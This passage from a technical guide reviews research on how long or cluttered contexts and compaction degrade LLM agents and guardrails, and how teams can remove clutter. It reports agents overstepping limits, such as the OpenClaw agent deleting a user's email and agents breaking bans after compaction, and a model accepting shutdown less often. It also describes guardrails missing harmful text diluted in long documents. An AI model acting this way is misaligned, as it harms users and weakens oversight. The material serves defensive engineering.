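In 94% of tests, five people had all marked the top-ranked sentence as a likely cause. But the study covers only eight constructed sessions with one model, Llama-3.1-70B, and the people were guessing at the cause too. The method could also miss an early line whose effect comes late. For example, the line about server B wouldn't make a test run on that server much more probable until the agent had a fix to test. Deleting the line from the complete record would reveal its effect. If a provider doesn't give access to probabilities, the team has to do many more runs and count how often the action recurs, as in the backup example.

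### Five possible causes

Suppose the agent breaks a standing rule more often in a cluttered context. The table gives a test for each possible cause.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Length itself | Lengthen the context but repeat the rule so that it keeps its share of the text | More violations |
| Dilution, the loss of influence as the rule's share of the text shrinks | Replace some neutral text with copies of the rule, at the same total length | Fewer violations |
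| Resemblance to the relevant text | Replace the similar text with unrelated text of the same length | Fewer violations |
| Position | Move the rule to the start or end of the context | Fewer violations |
| Conflict between sources | Edit the conflicting statement so that it agrees with the rule | Fewer violations |

Each test should change only one thing, which is hard. A test that repeats a rule should keep the copies together, because scattering them through the context also changes the rule's position. Even then, the agent may take the repetition as emphasis. If several causes act at once, more than one test will show a partial improvement. In Gamage's control with meaningless tool descriptions, for example, length accounted for part of the harm in one model and none of it in another.

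### How attention works

A language model uses a calculation called attention to combine information from different parts of its context. Before it produces a token, it gives every earlier token a score for how well that token matches the information sought at that step. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% and takes in information from each token in proportion to its share. A token's share is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all tokens. A token that scores 3 points higher than another therefore gets about 20 times (*e*³) as much attention.

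Because the shares add up to 100%, every added token takes some attention away from the others. If a relevant passage has *n* tokens that score *d* points above *m* unrelated tokens, its share is

*n* × *e*^*d* / (*n* × *e*^*d* + *m*).

If a passage has *n* = 100 tokens and scores *d* = 3 points above unrelated text, *n* × *e*^*d* is about 2,009. With 1,000 unrelated tokens alongside it, the passage's share is 2,009/(2,009 + 1,000), or 67%.

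| Text beside the relevant passage | Passage's share of attention |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 67% |
| 30,000 unrelated tokens | 6% |
| 1,000 tokens that score as high as the passage | 9% |
| About 20,000 unrelated tokens | 9% |

In this example, 1,000 tokens from a very similar contract take as much attention from the right one as 20,000 tokens of unrelated text.

Real models don't necessarily behave this way. They run many of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and repeat them over many layers. Scores differ between heads and change with the context, so some heads may give almost no attention to filler, even when there is a lot of it. A smaller share of attention doesn't always cause an error, either. Liu measured the eight heads most focused on the hidden code and found that Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well as in a short context until those heads'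 attention to the code fell to about 35%. Below that, performance dropped steeply.

### A few similar passages can do most of the harm

The same formula predicts what happens when only some of the surrounding text resembles the relevant passage. The passage above receives about 17% of the attention when it sits among 10,000 unrelated tokens. Its share falls to 6% if a tenth of those tokens score as high as the passage, and to 1% if all of them do, so the first tenth causes about two thirds of the total loss.

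*The First Drop of Ink* reports a similar pattern in accuracy. The researchers kept the context at 128,000 tokens and raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100%. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy came as that share rose from 0% to 10%. With a steady decline, the figure would have been 10%.

They also measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B, in the 1% to 2% of heads that contribute most to finding relevant text. Hard distractors scored 2 to 3 points below the passage with the answer, and easy distractors 7 to 10 points below. The average gap between hard and easy distractors was 5.83 points, which means a hard distractor gets about 340 times as much attention per token as an easy one. But the easy distractors were a few repeated filler sentences, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary off-topic documents.

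A team should remove all the similar documents before ruling out resemblance as the cause. If an agent confuses two customers' contracts, for example, removing half of the similar contracts may hardly help, and the team could wrongly conclude that resemblance isn't the cause.

Similar text may also contradict the relevant text, and in Liu's experiment the contradictions caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. The contexts contained statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when the other statements gave codes for other words. When at least one statement gave a different code for the same word, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%.

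However, nothing in the text showed which of the conflicting codes was correct, so a careful person would also have had to guess. A fair test of conflict needs a rule that determines the right answer, such as the rule in Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment that newer statements replace older ones. When instructions conflict, their authority may also affect which one the agent follows, as Xu and Wu suggest for stale instruction files.

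### LongGuard: harmful passages in long harmless texts

Dilution can also affect a guardrail model, which reads text and labels it safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. It placed short passages, some harmful and some not, inside harmless Wikipedia text. Each combined text was 256 to 32,768 words long.

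The share of harmful passages that the guardrails caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest texts. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to almost zero, and had already reached 14% at 4,096 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell the least, from 84% to 69%. The average share of harmless texts labeled safe barely changed, so a team that watched only for false alarms would probably not notice the problem.

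#### Separating dilution from length

In another set of texts, Chen and colleagues filled all the space with copies of the harmful passage, so the text got longer without diluting the harmful content. Detection fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%. In the matching comparison with harmless filler, it fell by 51 points, from 76% to 25%. Keeping the harmful passage's share of the text constant therefore removed about two thirds of the loss.

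Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to dilution, which probably explains most of it. But the copies also put harmful content at every position, and position mattered in these models. In user prompts of 16,384 words, the guardrails' detection rate was about 31 points higher for harmful passages at the start or end than for those in between. Chroma found no position effect in newer general models, so a team should test position on its own model. Some of the 50-point drop also comes from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. These made up as much as 40% of one guardrail's output at the longest length.

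#### From attention to verdict

To see how dilution leads to a missed detection, Chen and colleagues looked inside six of the guardrails. They measured three things:

1. **Attention.** At the point where the guardrail gives its verdict, the harmful passage received 3 to 5 times less attention in the longest texts than in the shortest.
2. **Score.** The guardrail scores "unsafe" and "safe" and chooses the higher. The average lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six models.
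3. **Verdict.** As that lead shrank or became negative, the guardrails labeled more harmful texts safe.

When copies of the passage filled the text, attention to harmful content rose and the scores did not generally decline. With harmless filler, attention, scores and detection were still correlated after the researchers adjusted for length. Some of that correlation could come from differences between the six models, which weakens the evidence.

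Two interventions give better evidence of a cause. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the guardrails caught 47.8% of harmful passages. When the researchers hid all the filler, detection rose to 70.2%. When they hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guardrails flagged the text as unsafe 24.0% of the time. Shortening the text therefore helped only if the harmful passage remained. The 24.0% also suggests that the guardrails would have flagged some of the original texts even without the harmful passage.

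In the second intervention, the researchers increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favored it. Multiplying the attention by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in the selected heads influences the verdict, but the gains are small compared with the 50-point drop, so much of the failure must involve other parts of the model.

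Sharpening attention, which concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores, had opposite effects in the two studies of attention. In *The First Drop of Ink*, sharpening attention in every head made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate. Chen and colleagues sharpened only selected heads, and their guardrails' scores on five benchmarks rose by about 13 points on average. The choice of heads may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

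Findings also conflict on how the filler's topic affects performance. Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage raised detection by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler, although similar text usually makes questions harder to answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk. Related text also contains no competing answer that the guardrail could select by mistake.

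#### Checking text in chunks

If dilution is the problem, checking a long text in small pieces should help. Chen and colleagues split each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and labeled the whole text unsafe if any chunk was. They chose the chunk size based on the guardrail and the length and type of text. On five benchmarks, this raised the average score by about 22 points. Most of these scores combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Chunking took about three times as much computation for the longest texts.

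Chunking also causes more false alarms, because each chunk is another chance for a mistake. On the main benchmark, the false alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%. At 32,768 words, it was 75% with 64-word chunks and 35% with 512-word chunks.

#### When a guardrail watches an agent

These guardrails miss harmful content in text like a long agent session, where one harmful command may take up ten words among thousands of words of tool output. Chen and colleagues didn't test agent sessions, but detection also fell when the filler was conversations or source code.

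The guardrail should therefore check each proposed action separately, together with the request and the rules that apply to it. Checking chunks of the raw log is less reliable because an action may be harmful only because of something in another chunk. For example, an email to a supplier looks innocent in a chunk that doesn't include the ban on emailing outsiders.

Guardrails can also distort a paired test. If a guardrail grades full session logs, it will probably miss more violations in the cluttered runs because those logs are longer. The clutter could then appear harmless, or even helpful, although it made the agent less safe. This is another reason to keep the clutter out of the grader's input.

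### Does length do harm on its own?

The guardrails got worse as the text grew longer, even when copies of the harmful passage filled it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length itself hurts performance, even when a model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two.

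With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could copy the evidence and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems. Yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without the filler. The copying was a separate task, so it shows that the model could find the evidence but doesn't show whether it used all of it when answering.

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction:

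- With blank space as filler, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens.
- With the blank space moved in front of the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, they lost up to 20 points.
- With the filler hidden from attention but still counted in the position numbering, they lost between 7.9 and 50 points. Llama's score on coding problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%.

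The scores of larger commercial models generally dropped less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 points on math, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on math.

Liu objects that the test with hidden filler leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which a model never sees in training, so the gap itself may cause the harm. In Liu's search for a code among 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with neutral filler visible and only 48% to 54% with the same filler hidden. This is strong evidence for that task, but finding a code is easier than solving a problem. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and the experiment with the evidence next to the question, which has no such gap, supports Du and colleagues on that point.

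*The First Drop of Ink* offers more evidence that similar text is only part of the problem. Starting with a context of about 131,000 tokens, the researchers removed only hard distractors in one test and only random documents in another. As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both tests. If hard distractors took almost all the attention, removing random documents should have barely helped. Either random documents also compete strongly for attention, or length itself does some harm.

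To get around the length effect, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh context that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B's score on math problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

A team can use the same procedure for diagnosis. If an agent can't quote the ban on emailing outsiders when asked, it has probably lost track of the rule, possibly because of dilution, position or similar text. If it quotes the ban correctly but obeys it only in a short context, it can find the rule but doesn't reliably apply it. Asking for the quote reminds the agent of the rule, so this test needs its own copy of the session.

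### Too much reasoning and too little

Clutter can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning helps models ignore irrelevant text, using problems whose answer was always two. A typical problem began with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, continued with up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and ended with the question of how many fruits you have.

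Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. It didn't fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, so confusion may have caused R1's long answers, as it may have caused the long answers Lee and colleagues saw on NoisyBench. Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning whether or not the researchers set the amount, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did the harm. The models often returned to the distractors after considering the simple answer, apparently because they tried to use everything in the prompt.

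OpenAI's o3 was steadier. It even improved with more reasoning when the distractors were pieces of Python code and the researchers set how much it reasoned.

Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was less willing to be turned off after longer reasoning. The share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Those questions contained no added distractors, so the result doesn't show that clutter makes a model less safe. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or unclear.

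Later work found that clutter can shorten reasoning instead. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before difficult math and science problems, or had the model solve an unrelated problem first. This shortened reasoning by as much as 74%. When math problems followed Shakespeare passages, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

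Most of the reduction came after the model had found a first answer, when it would normally check its work. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut off the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and let the model continue from the same point. It stopped reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time without irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

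The kind of clutter may explain why one study found too much reasoning and the other too little. The mathematical statements seem to belong to the problem, so a model may keep trying to use them. The models recognized the Shakespeare text as irrelevant and moved on, but still checked their answers less. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 more stable. This fits both results, since some reasoning can help even if a lot doesn't.

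To find out which problem an agent has, a team can run the task with and without the clutter at two levels of reasoning. If the clutter does more harm at the higher level, the agent is probably dwelling on it. If the agent reasons less when the clutter is present, it may be skipping checks. Rodionov and colleagues found that asking for more effort in the prompt didn't prevent this. When they had Gemma 4 31B recheck its math answers, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the context and to 71.8% after they removed it, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

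## Which clutter to remove, and how

A team that knows clutter is affecting its agent can review the instruction file and shorten the list of tools before a session starts, clear old tool outputs while the session runs, move unrelated work to a separate context, and restate the most important rules just before they apply. Any of these steps can remove something the agent needs, so the team should rerun a few paired tests after each one.

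### Review the instruction file

The instruction file is the first thing to review because the agent reads it in every session. The review is mainly for finding incorrect lines, since shortening a correct file seems to achieve little.

The best evidence on length comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which covers 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The configuration file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked", which it never did without being told. It complied for 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500, differences that could be due to chance. Moving the rule within the file or splitting the guidance over several files made no detectable difference either. Compliance was also about the same with a second file that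 banned such comments (64.1%) as without it (63.7%), perhaps because the main file presented "@tracked" as an audit requirement and the ban read like a matter of style.

The experiment used one simple, harmless rule, and 500 lines is short compared with the handbooks of up to 124 pages that Panavas and colleagues tested. The experiment also had about a three in ten chance of missing a 10-point effect of file size. Still, it does not support the common advice to keep these files under a few hundred lines.

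Evidence on whether the files help at all is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 bugs from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from lesser-known ones. Compared with no file, agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on the second set. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the develop
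-written files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%. McMillan cites this study as showing that the files tend to reduce success, but the study concludes only that they don't generally improve it.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that overviews of the project didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. But agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. A file can therefore change an agent's actions without changing its success rate, which is why a single wrong line can matter so much.

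*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared two agents and found no clear benefit either. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file, 55.6% with the full file in its prompt and 55.6% with pages it could read on demand. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% in the same three conditions. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. In the near misses, agents failed through coding mistakes, and no fact in the file would have helped. In one project, however, the file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. Khatri noticed this drop only afterwards, on a handful of tasks, but the suite's running time is the kind of fact an agent can't easily learn from the code.

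*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 bugs that the model solved only some of the time. It fixed 50.0% of them with no rules, 63.8% with expert rules and 63.8% with rules from randomly chosen projects. No single comparison was significant, so the main evidence that rules help is that all seven sets of rules beat the no-rule score. But all seven were compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky baseline run would make them all look good. In the study's second experiment, the average score without rules was 60.3%. Only two of the seven sets beat that, and four fell below it. The results are better evidence that generic rules have little effect than that random rules help.

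In the second experiment, the researchers found no decline as the number of rules rose from 0 to 50. In the third experiment, they removed 18 expert rules one at a time. The three rules whose removal did the most harm were all bans, such as the one on refactoring unrelated code. The four whose removal helped most were all positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. This result is suggestive at best, because the experiment used 35 tasks and the benchmark rewards small fixes.

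#### Why the files keep growing

Teams add instructions much more readily than they delete them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the number in a file more than tripled over its life. About two thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. Files grew faster after a rewrite than before it.

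Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a line is there and can't safely find out by experiment. If two lines cover the same requirement, each looks useless while the other remains, so testing one deletion at a time isn't enough. The median file has 39 instructions, and testing every combination would take about 550 billion tests. Writing down why each line is there makes these tests unnecessary.

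To test this remedy, Chakrabarti had AI maintainers build up a list of instructions to meet hidden requirements, with feedback only on what had failed. Some could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it. Later maintainers saw the comments, but the model following the instructions didn't. After 51 rounds, lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the reference list, and lists with comments were 1.4% longer. The comments kept the lists short but didn't increase the share of requirements met, which was 44.0% with or without them, compared with 85.6% for the reference list.

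In 11 real instruction files, a maintainer with reconstructed reasons cut the average number of instructions from 111 to 92, and the share of instructions that agents satisfied rose from 42.1% to 44.2%. The abstract's figure of 17.7% is larger because it compares the result with worse edits of the same files, not with the originals. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

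Limiting the length of an instruction file mostly moves the text elsewhere. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project whose main instruction file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. Its developer then capped the file, which was down to 1,435 words by the end of the study. But rules moved into files that the agent loads on demand, and after 41 days the total rule text was three times its original size. The cap reduced what the agent read each time, but left more text that could become outdated.

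A reviewer should therefore ask who wrote each line, why, and whether the reason still holds. Stale lines need the most care because, as Xu and Wu point out, they often describe old code in the form of a command, and the command sounds just as firm after the code has changed. Correcting such a line usually works better than deleting it. Overviews and generic advice can be deleted. A ban should stay until somebody who knows its purpose confirms that it no longer applies. This review takes a person's time, and it goes wrong when the reviewer assumes that a rule has no purpose because none is given.

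### Load only the tools the task needs

Unused tool descriptions are easier to remove, because a team usually knows in advance which services a task involves. The harness can load a fixed list of tools for each kind of task. It can also offer a tool search, so that a description enters the context only when the model searches for that tool. Anthropic recommends tool search for long-running agents.

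The best evidence that this affects rule-following is Gamage's study, in which models broke rules in fewer reports without the 20 irrelevant descriptions, especially early in the session. Leaving out irrelevant descriptions requires either an extra step for each search or upkeep of the lists. Changing the list mid-session takes more computation, because the descriptions come near the start of the prompt and the provider must reprocess everything after them.

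Hiding tool descriptions fails when the agent unexpectedly needs one of the hidden tools. For example, an agent that can't look up who owns a file may guess. Hiding a description also doesn't remove the agent's permissions. An agent with a command line may still be able to send email without the email tool, so the team has to remove that access separately.

### Clear old tool outputs

Tool outputs take up the most space in the context, and clearing them has the most experimental evidence. In observation masking, the harness replaces each output older than a set number of turns with a short placeholder, but keeps the agent's reasoning and the record of its tool calls.

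*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarizing on 500 software bugs. Masking kept the latest ten outputs. The table gives the share of bugs solved and the average cost per bug.

| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
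| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five set-ups and did about as well as summarizing, which is more complicated. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but its results mark both drops in the last row as significant. The best number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. In OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping ten outputs hurt performance badly, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58.

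In later studies, the benefit varied with the task and the model. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent itemizing expense reports completed 71.0% of the work with its full history and 79.0% with only the last five tool calls. Adding a short summary of earlier progress raised this to 91.6% and used just 3.4% more tokens. With the full history, old copies of the forms misled the agent. With pruning alone, it sometimes stopped too early, apparently because it had lost track of what it had done.

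For agents that search the web, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that masking gained 11.7 points for Qwen3.5-35B but only 0.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-OSS-120B, masking made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. The runs it made wrong also used more compute, because the agent kept searching.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports larger gains from its version of clearing, context editing. On an internal set of search tasks, context editing improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when the agent could also save notes to files. In a 100-turn search test, it cut token use by 84%. Anthropic gives no underlying scores, and without clearing, some runs in the 100-turn test would have run out of context and failed. The figures therefore don't show how much clearing helps an agent that still has context left.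 Anthropic's current documentation recommends compaction as the main strategy for most uses and clearing for finer control.

#### When clearing costs more than it saves

Clearing always shortens the context, but it can raise the bill, because the provider has to process everything after the cleared text again at full price. Suppose cached text, which the provider can reuse, costs a fraction *c* of the normal price, and the harness clears *R* tokens with *K* tokens after them. Ignoring any fee for storing the new version, clearing pays for itself after

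*K* × (1 − *c*) / (*R* × *c*) calls.

If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, it takes 90 calls to recover the cost of clearing one 2,000-token output that is followed by 20,000 tokens. Clearing 73,000 tokens at once, with 12,000 after them, recovers its cost by the second call.

*Context Has a Price* (2026) measured the cost of masking on 115 coding tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash. With cached text priced at a tenth of uncached text, delaying masking until it was likely to save money cost 12.7% less than no masking and 37% less than masking on every turn. These figures imply that masking on every turn cost about 39% more than no masking. The savings in *The Complexity Trap* may therefore not carry over to a provider with cheap cached text. Anthropic offers a setting that clears text only if it can remove a minimum number of tokens.

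#### What clearing can delete

These figures cover task scores and costs. Lindenbauer and colleagues didn't measure whether masking changed how often agents broke rules or took harmful actions, and Anthropic doesn't report this for context editing.

Anthropic's guide *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls clearing tool results one of the safest ways to recover space, because the agent can call the tool again if it needs the result. A second call can recover a file that hasn't changed, but not a warning that appeared once or the contents of a database before the agent altered it. The agent also has to realize that it needs the missing text.

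Rules that the agent reads from a file are at particular risk, because they count as tool output and harnesses usually clear the oldest outputs first. In Gamage's study, the model read its policy file on turn 2, so clearing by age would have removed the rules before almost anything else. Anthropic lets a team exempt chosen tools from clearing, and the tool that reads policies is a good candidate. Putting the rules in the system prompt is safer still.

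An agent's context may lose even the outputs that a clearing method is set to protect. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a comparison of ways to compress an agent's context, the clearing method keeps the three latest results. If that doesn't free enough space, a fallback can remove those too. A team should therefore test its settings with a context well over the limit.

Another option is to let the agent choose what to archive and restore it later. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this, with the user's messages protected from archiving. On one design task, the agent used 63% fewer tokens, but its result scored 4 out of 12 instead of 6. One task is weak evidence, but it shows why token savings should be reported with a quality score.

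### Move unrelated work to a separate context

Clearing tool outputs leaves the messages and reasoning of a finished task in place. Starting a new session removes those too, and works well when the subject changes, such as from renaming reports to fixing a bug. The agent can save what it still needs in notes outside the context. In He's guide, for example, a research agent reads eight reviews of about 41,000 tokens each, and a later session should start from the agent's notes instead of rereading all eight.

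Within one task, the harness can start a subagent, a second agent with its own context. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, describes subagents that each use tens of thousands of tokens but return only a condensed result. An agent fixing the invoice export could have a subagent search the logs and return only the three relevant lines.

The evidence for separate contexts is mostly indirect. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a small model did better at math in a fresh context that held only the relevant facts. Menon and colleagues' results on inherited drift suggest passing on conclusions rather than the full log. Neither experiment tested a subagent on office or coding work.

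Starting a new context can mean repeated work, since the new agent may have to reread files and the user may have to explain the task again. The more serious risk is that the new agent won't know a rule the user has set. Suppose the user banned emails to outsiders in the first conversation, and the agent then asks a subagent to "get the supplier to confirm the price". The subagent has never seen the ban and will probably write to the supplier. The harness should copy the standing rules word for word into every new context, because an agent that writes its own handover may leave them out. The results a subagent returns also need care, since a condensed answer can omit a warning that the subagent came across.

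### Restate important rules late

The last step is to add text by repeating a rule just before the agent needs it. This may help if the agent follows the rule less reliably the longer it works.

McMillan found such a decline within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered its odds of including the "@tracked" comment by about 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 69% of the time on its eleventh. But one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline, and compliance stayed high throughout for some kinds of file. McMillan noticed the effect only during the analysis and didn't test whether a reminder reverses it.

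Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in are better evidence for reminders. The reminders worked far more often when they were the last thing in the context than when three more turns followed them. A reminder given at the start of an afternoon's work may therefore have little effect on an email the agent sends at the end of it. It would be better for the harness to insert the rule just before the agent acts, for example before it sends an email or runs the tests. This takes a few dozen tokens and, because the text goes at the end, leaves the cached part of the prompt intact.

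Restating a rule backfires if the rule is out of date, because the agent then sees the wrong instruction last. Restating rules also creates more copies to update. The harness should take the wording from a single maintained list. It should also enforce important bans with a permission check, in case the agent ignores the reminder.

### The five steps in the 120,000-token session

In the invoice example, the agent has 98,550 tokens of clutter in its context just before it tests its fix. The table assumes that the team identifies all the clutter correctly, and it doesn't count the short placeholders that remain after clearing.

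| After this step | Tokens in the context | Clutter left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing removed | 120,000 | 98,550 |
| Correct the line about server B | 120,000 | 98,500 |
| Load only the tools the fix needs | 108,000 | 86,500 |
| Clear the tool outputs it no longer needs | 35,000 | 13,500 |
| Continue in a session without the finished task | 21,500 | 0 |
| Restate the rules on testing and email | 21,600 | 0 |

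A real harness would do worse, because it clears outputs by age, regardless of whether the agent still needs them. It would probably leave some recent clutter and delete some old source code that the agent then has to read again.

The first step saves no tokens, so a team that ranked the steps by tokens saved would start with the tool outputs and might never get to the line about server B.

### A finished log that still mattered

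Now suppose the 13,500 tokens from the finished task included something useful. That morning, the agent asked about a file called export_march.csv while renaming reports. The user replied, "Leave that one alone. The auditors need it and there's no other copy." The agent skipped the file and finished the job. Nobody wrote the instruction down anywhere else.

When the user moves on to the invoice bug, the team starts a new session to remove the old log. The agent fixes the bug and creates several test exports. The user then asks it to delete the old exports from the folder. It finds export_march.csv among them, sees nothing to distinguish it from the others, and deletes it.

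The agent couldn't have recovered the instruction by calling a tool again, because it had no indication that the instruction existed. Tests of the bug fix alone would have missed the loss, because the fix is the same with or without the log and only the cleanup at the end is affected.

Clearing only the tool outputs would have kept the user's reply. But if the same warning had come from a colleague through a chat tool, it would have been a tool output, and clearing could have removed it.

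Before discarding a log, someone should search it for instructions that still apply after the task ends. Looking for phrases such as "don't", "leave", "only copy" and "until" is a good start, but it will miss some. The team could have added one line to the standing rules: "Do not delete export_march.csv. The auditors need it and there is no other copy." That line takes about 20 tokens, so the team could still have removed nearly all of the 13,500. It should also have made the file read-only and kept the full log outside the context, where a person could check it before approving the deletion.

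## How to shorten a history without losing its safety rules

Compaction can delete a ban on emailing outsiders because the summary is meant to let the work continue, and an agent can fix a bug without the ban. A summarizer can also easily treat the ban as clutter because it is old and nobody has mentioned it recently. *Slipstream* (2026) describes agents that compact well before their context is full, to avoid the decline in performance that comes with long contexts. A team that compacts for this reason may cause the kind of misbehavior it wanted to prevent. The summary gives no sign that a rule was dropped, whereas a rule that has only lost influence in a long context is still in the text.

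### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email without permission. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to," according to the software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the instruction. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

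Ahmed (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and Krebs on Security (2026) also covered it. Both accounts are based on Yue's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* likewise presents the case as Yue's report.

The lost instruction may not fully explain the agent's behavior. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that one might have remained. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes. Those messages may not have reached the model while it was working.

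*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspected cause with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest deletions and not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the history, and the user sent a short message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions.

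"Continue" is ambiguous, and the agent received it only after compaction, so the message could have caused some of the deletions. But the agent deleted email more often when the summary had lost the instruction (28 of 75 sessions, or 37%) than when the summary had kept it (2 of 25, or 8%). When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

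### Nine rules before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (June 2026) tests the same failure on more rules and models. Each session begins with a rule, continues with ordinary work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfill only by breaking the rule. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so a refusal is unlikely to come from missing details. A program then checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

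Five of the nine rules are specific to an organization, and the other four match norms that models learn in training. The table shows how much the violation rate rose after compaction, averaged over seven models.

| What the rule forbids | Kind of rule | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---:|
| Emails in a language other than English | Organization | 67 points |
| Emails to outsiders | Organization | 62 points |
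| Status reports by email | Organization | 43 points |
| Purchases above $100 | Organization | 43 points |
| Database changes outside one region | Organization | 33 points |
| Deleting tables from a live database | Existing norm | 14 points |
| Reading a private login key | Existing norm | 10 points |
| Revealing a customer's social security number | Existing norm | 0 points |
| Turning off audit logs | Existing norm | 0 points |

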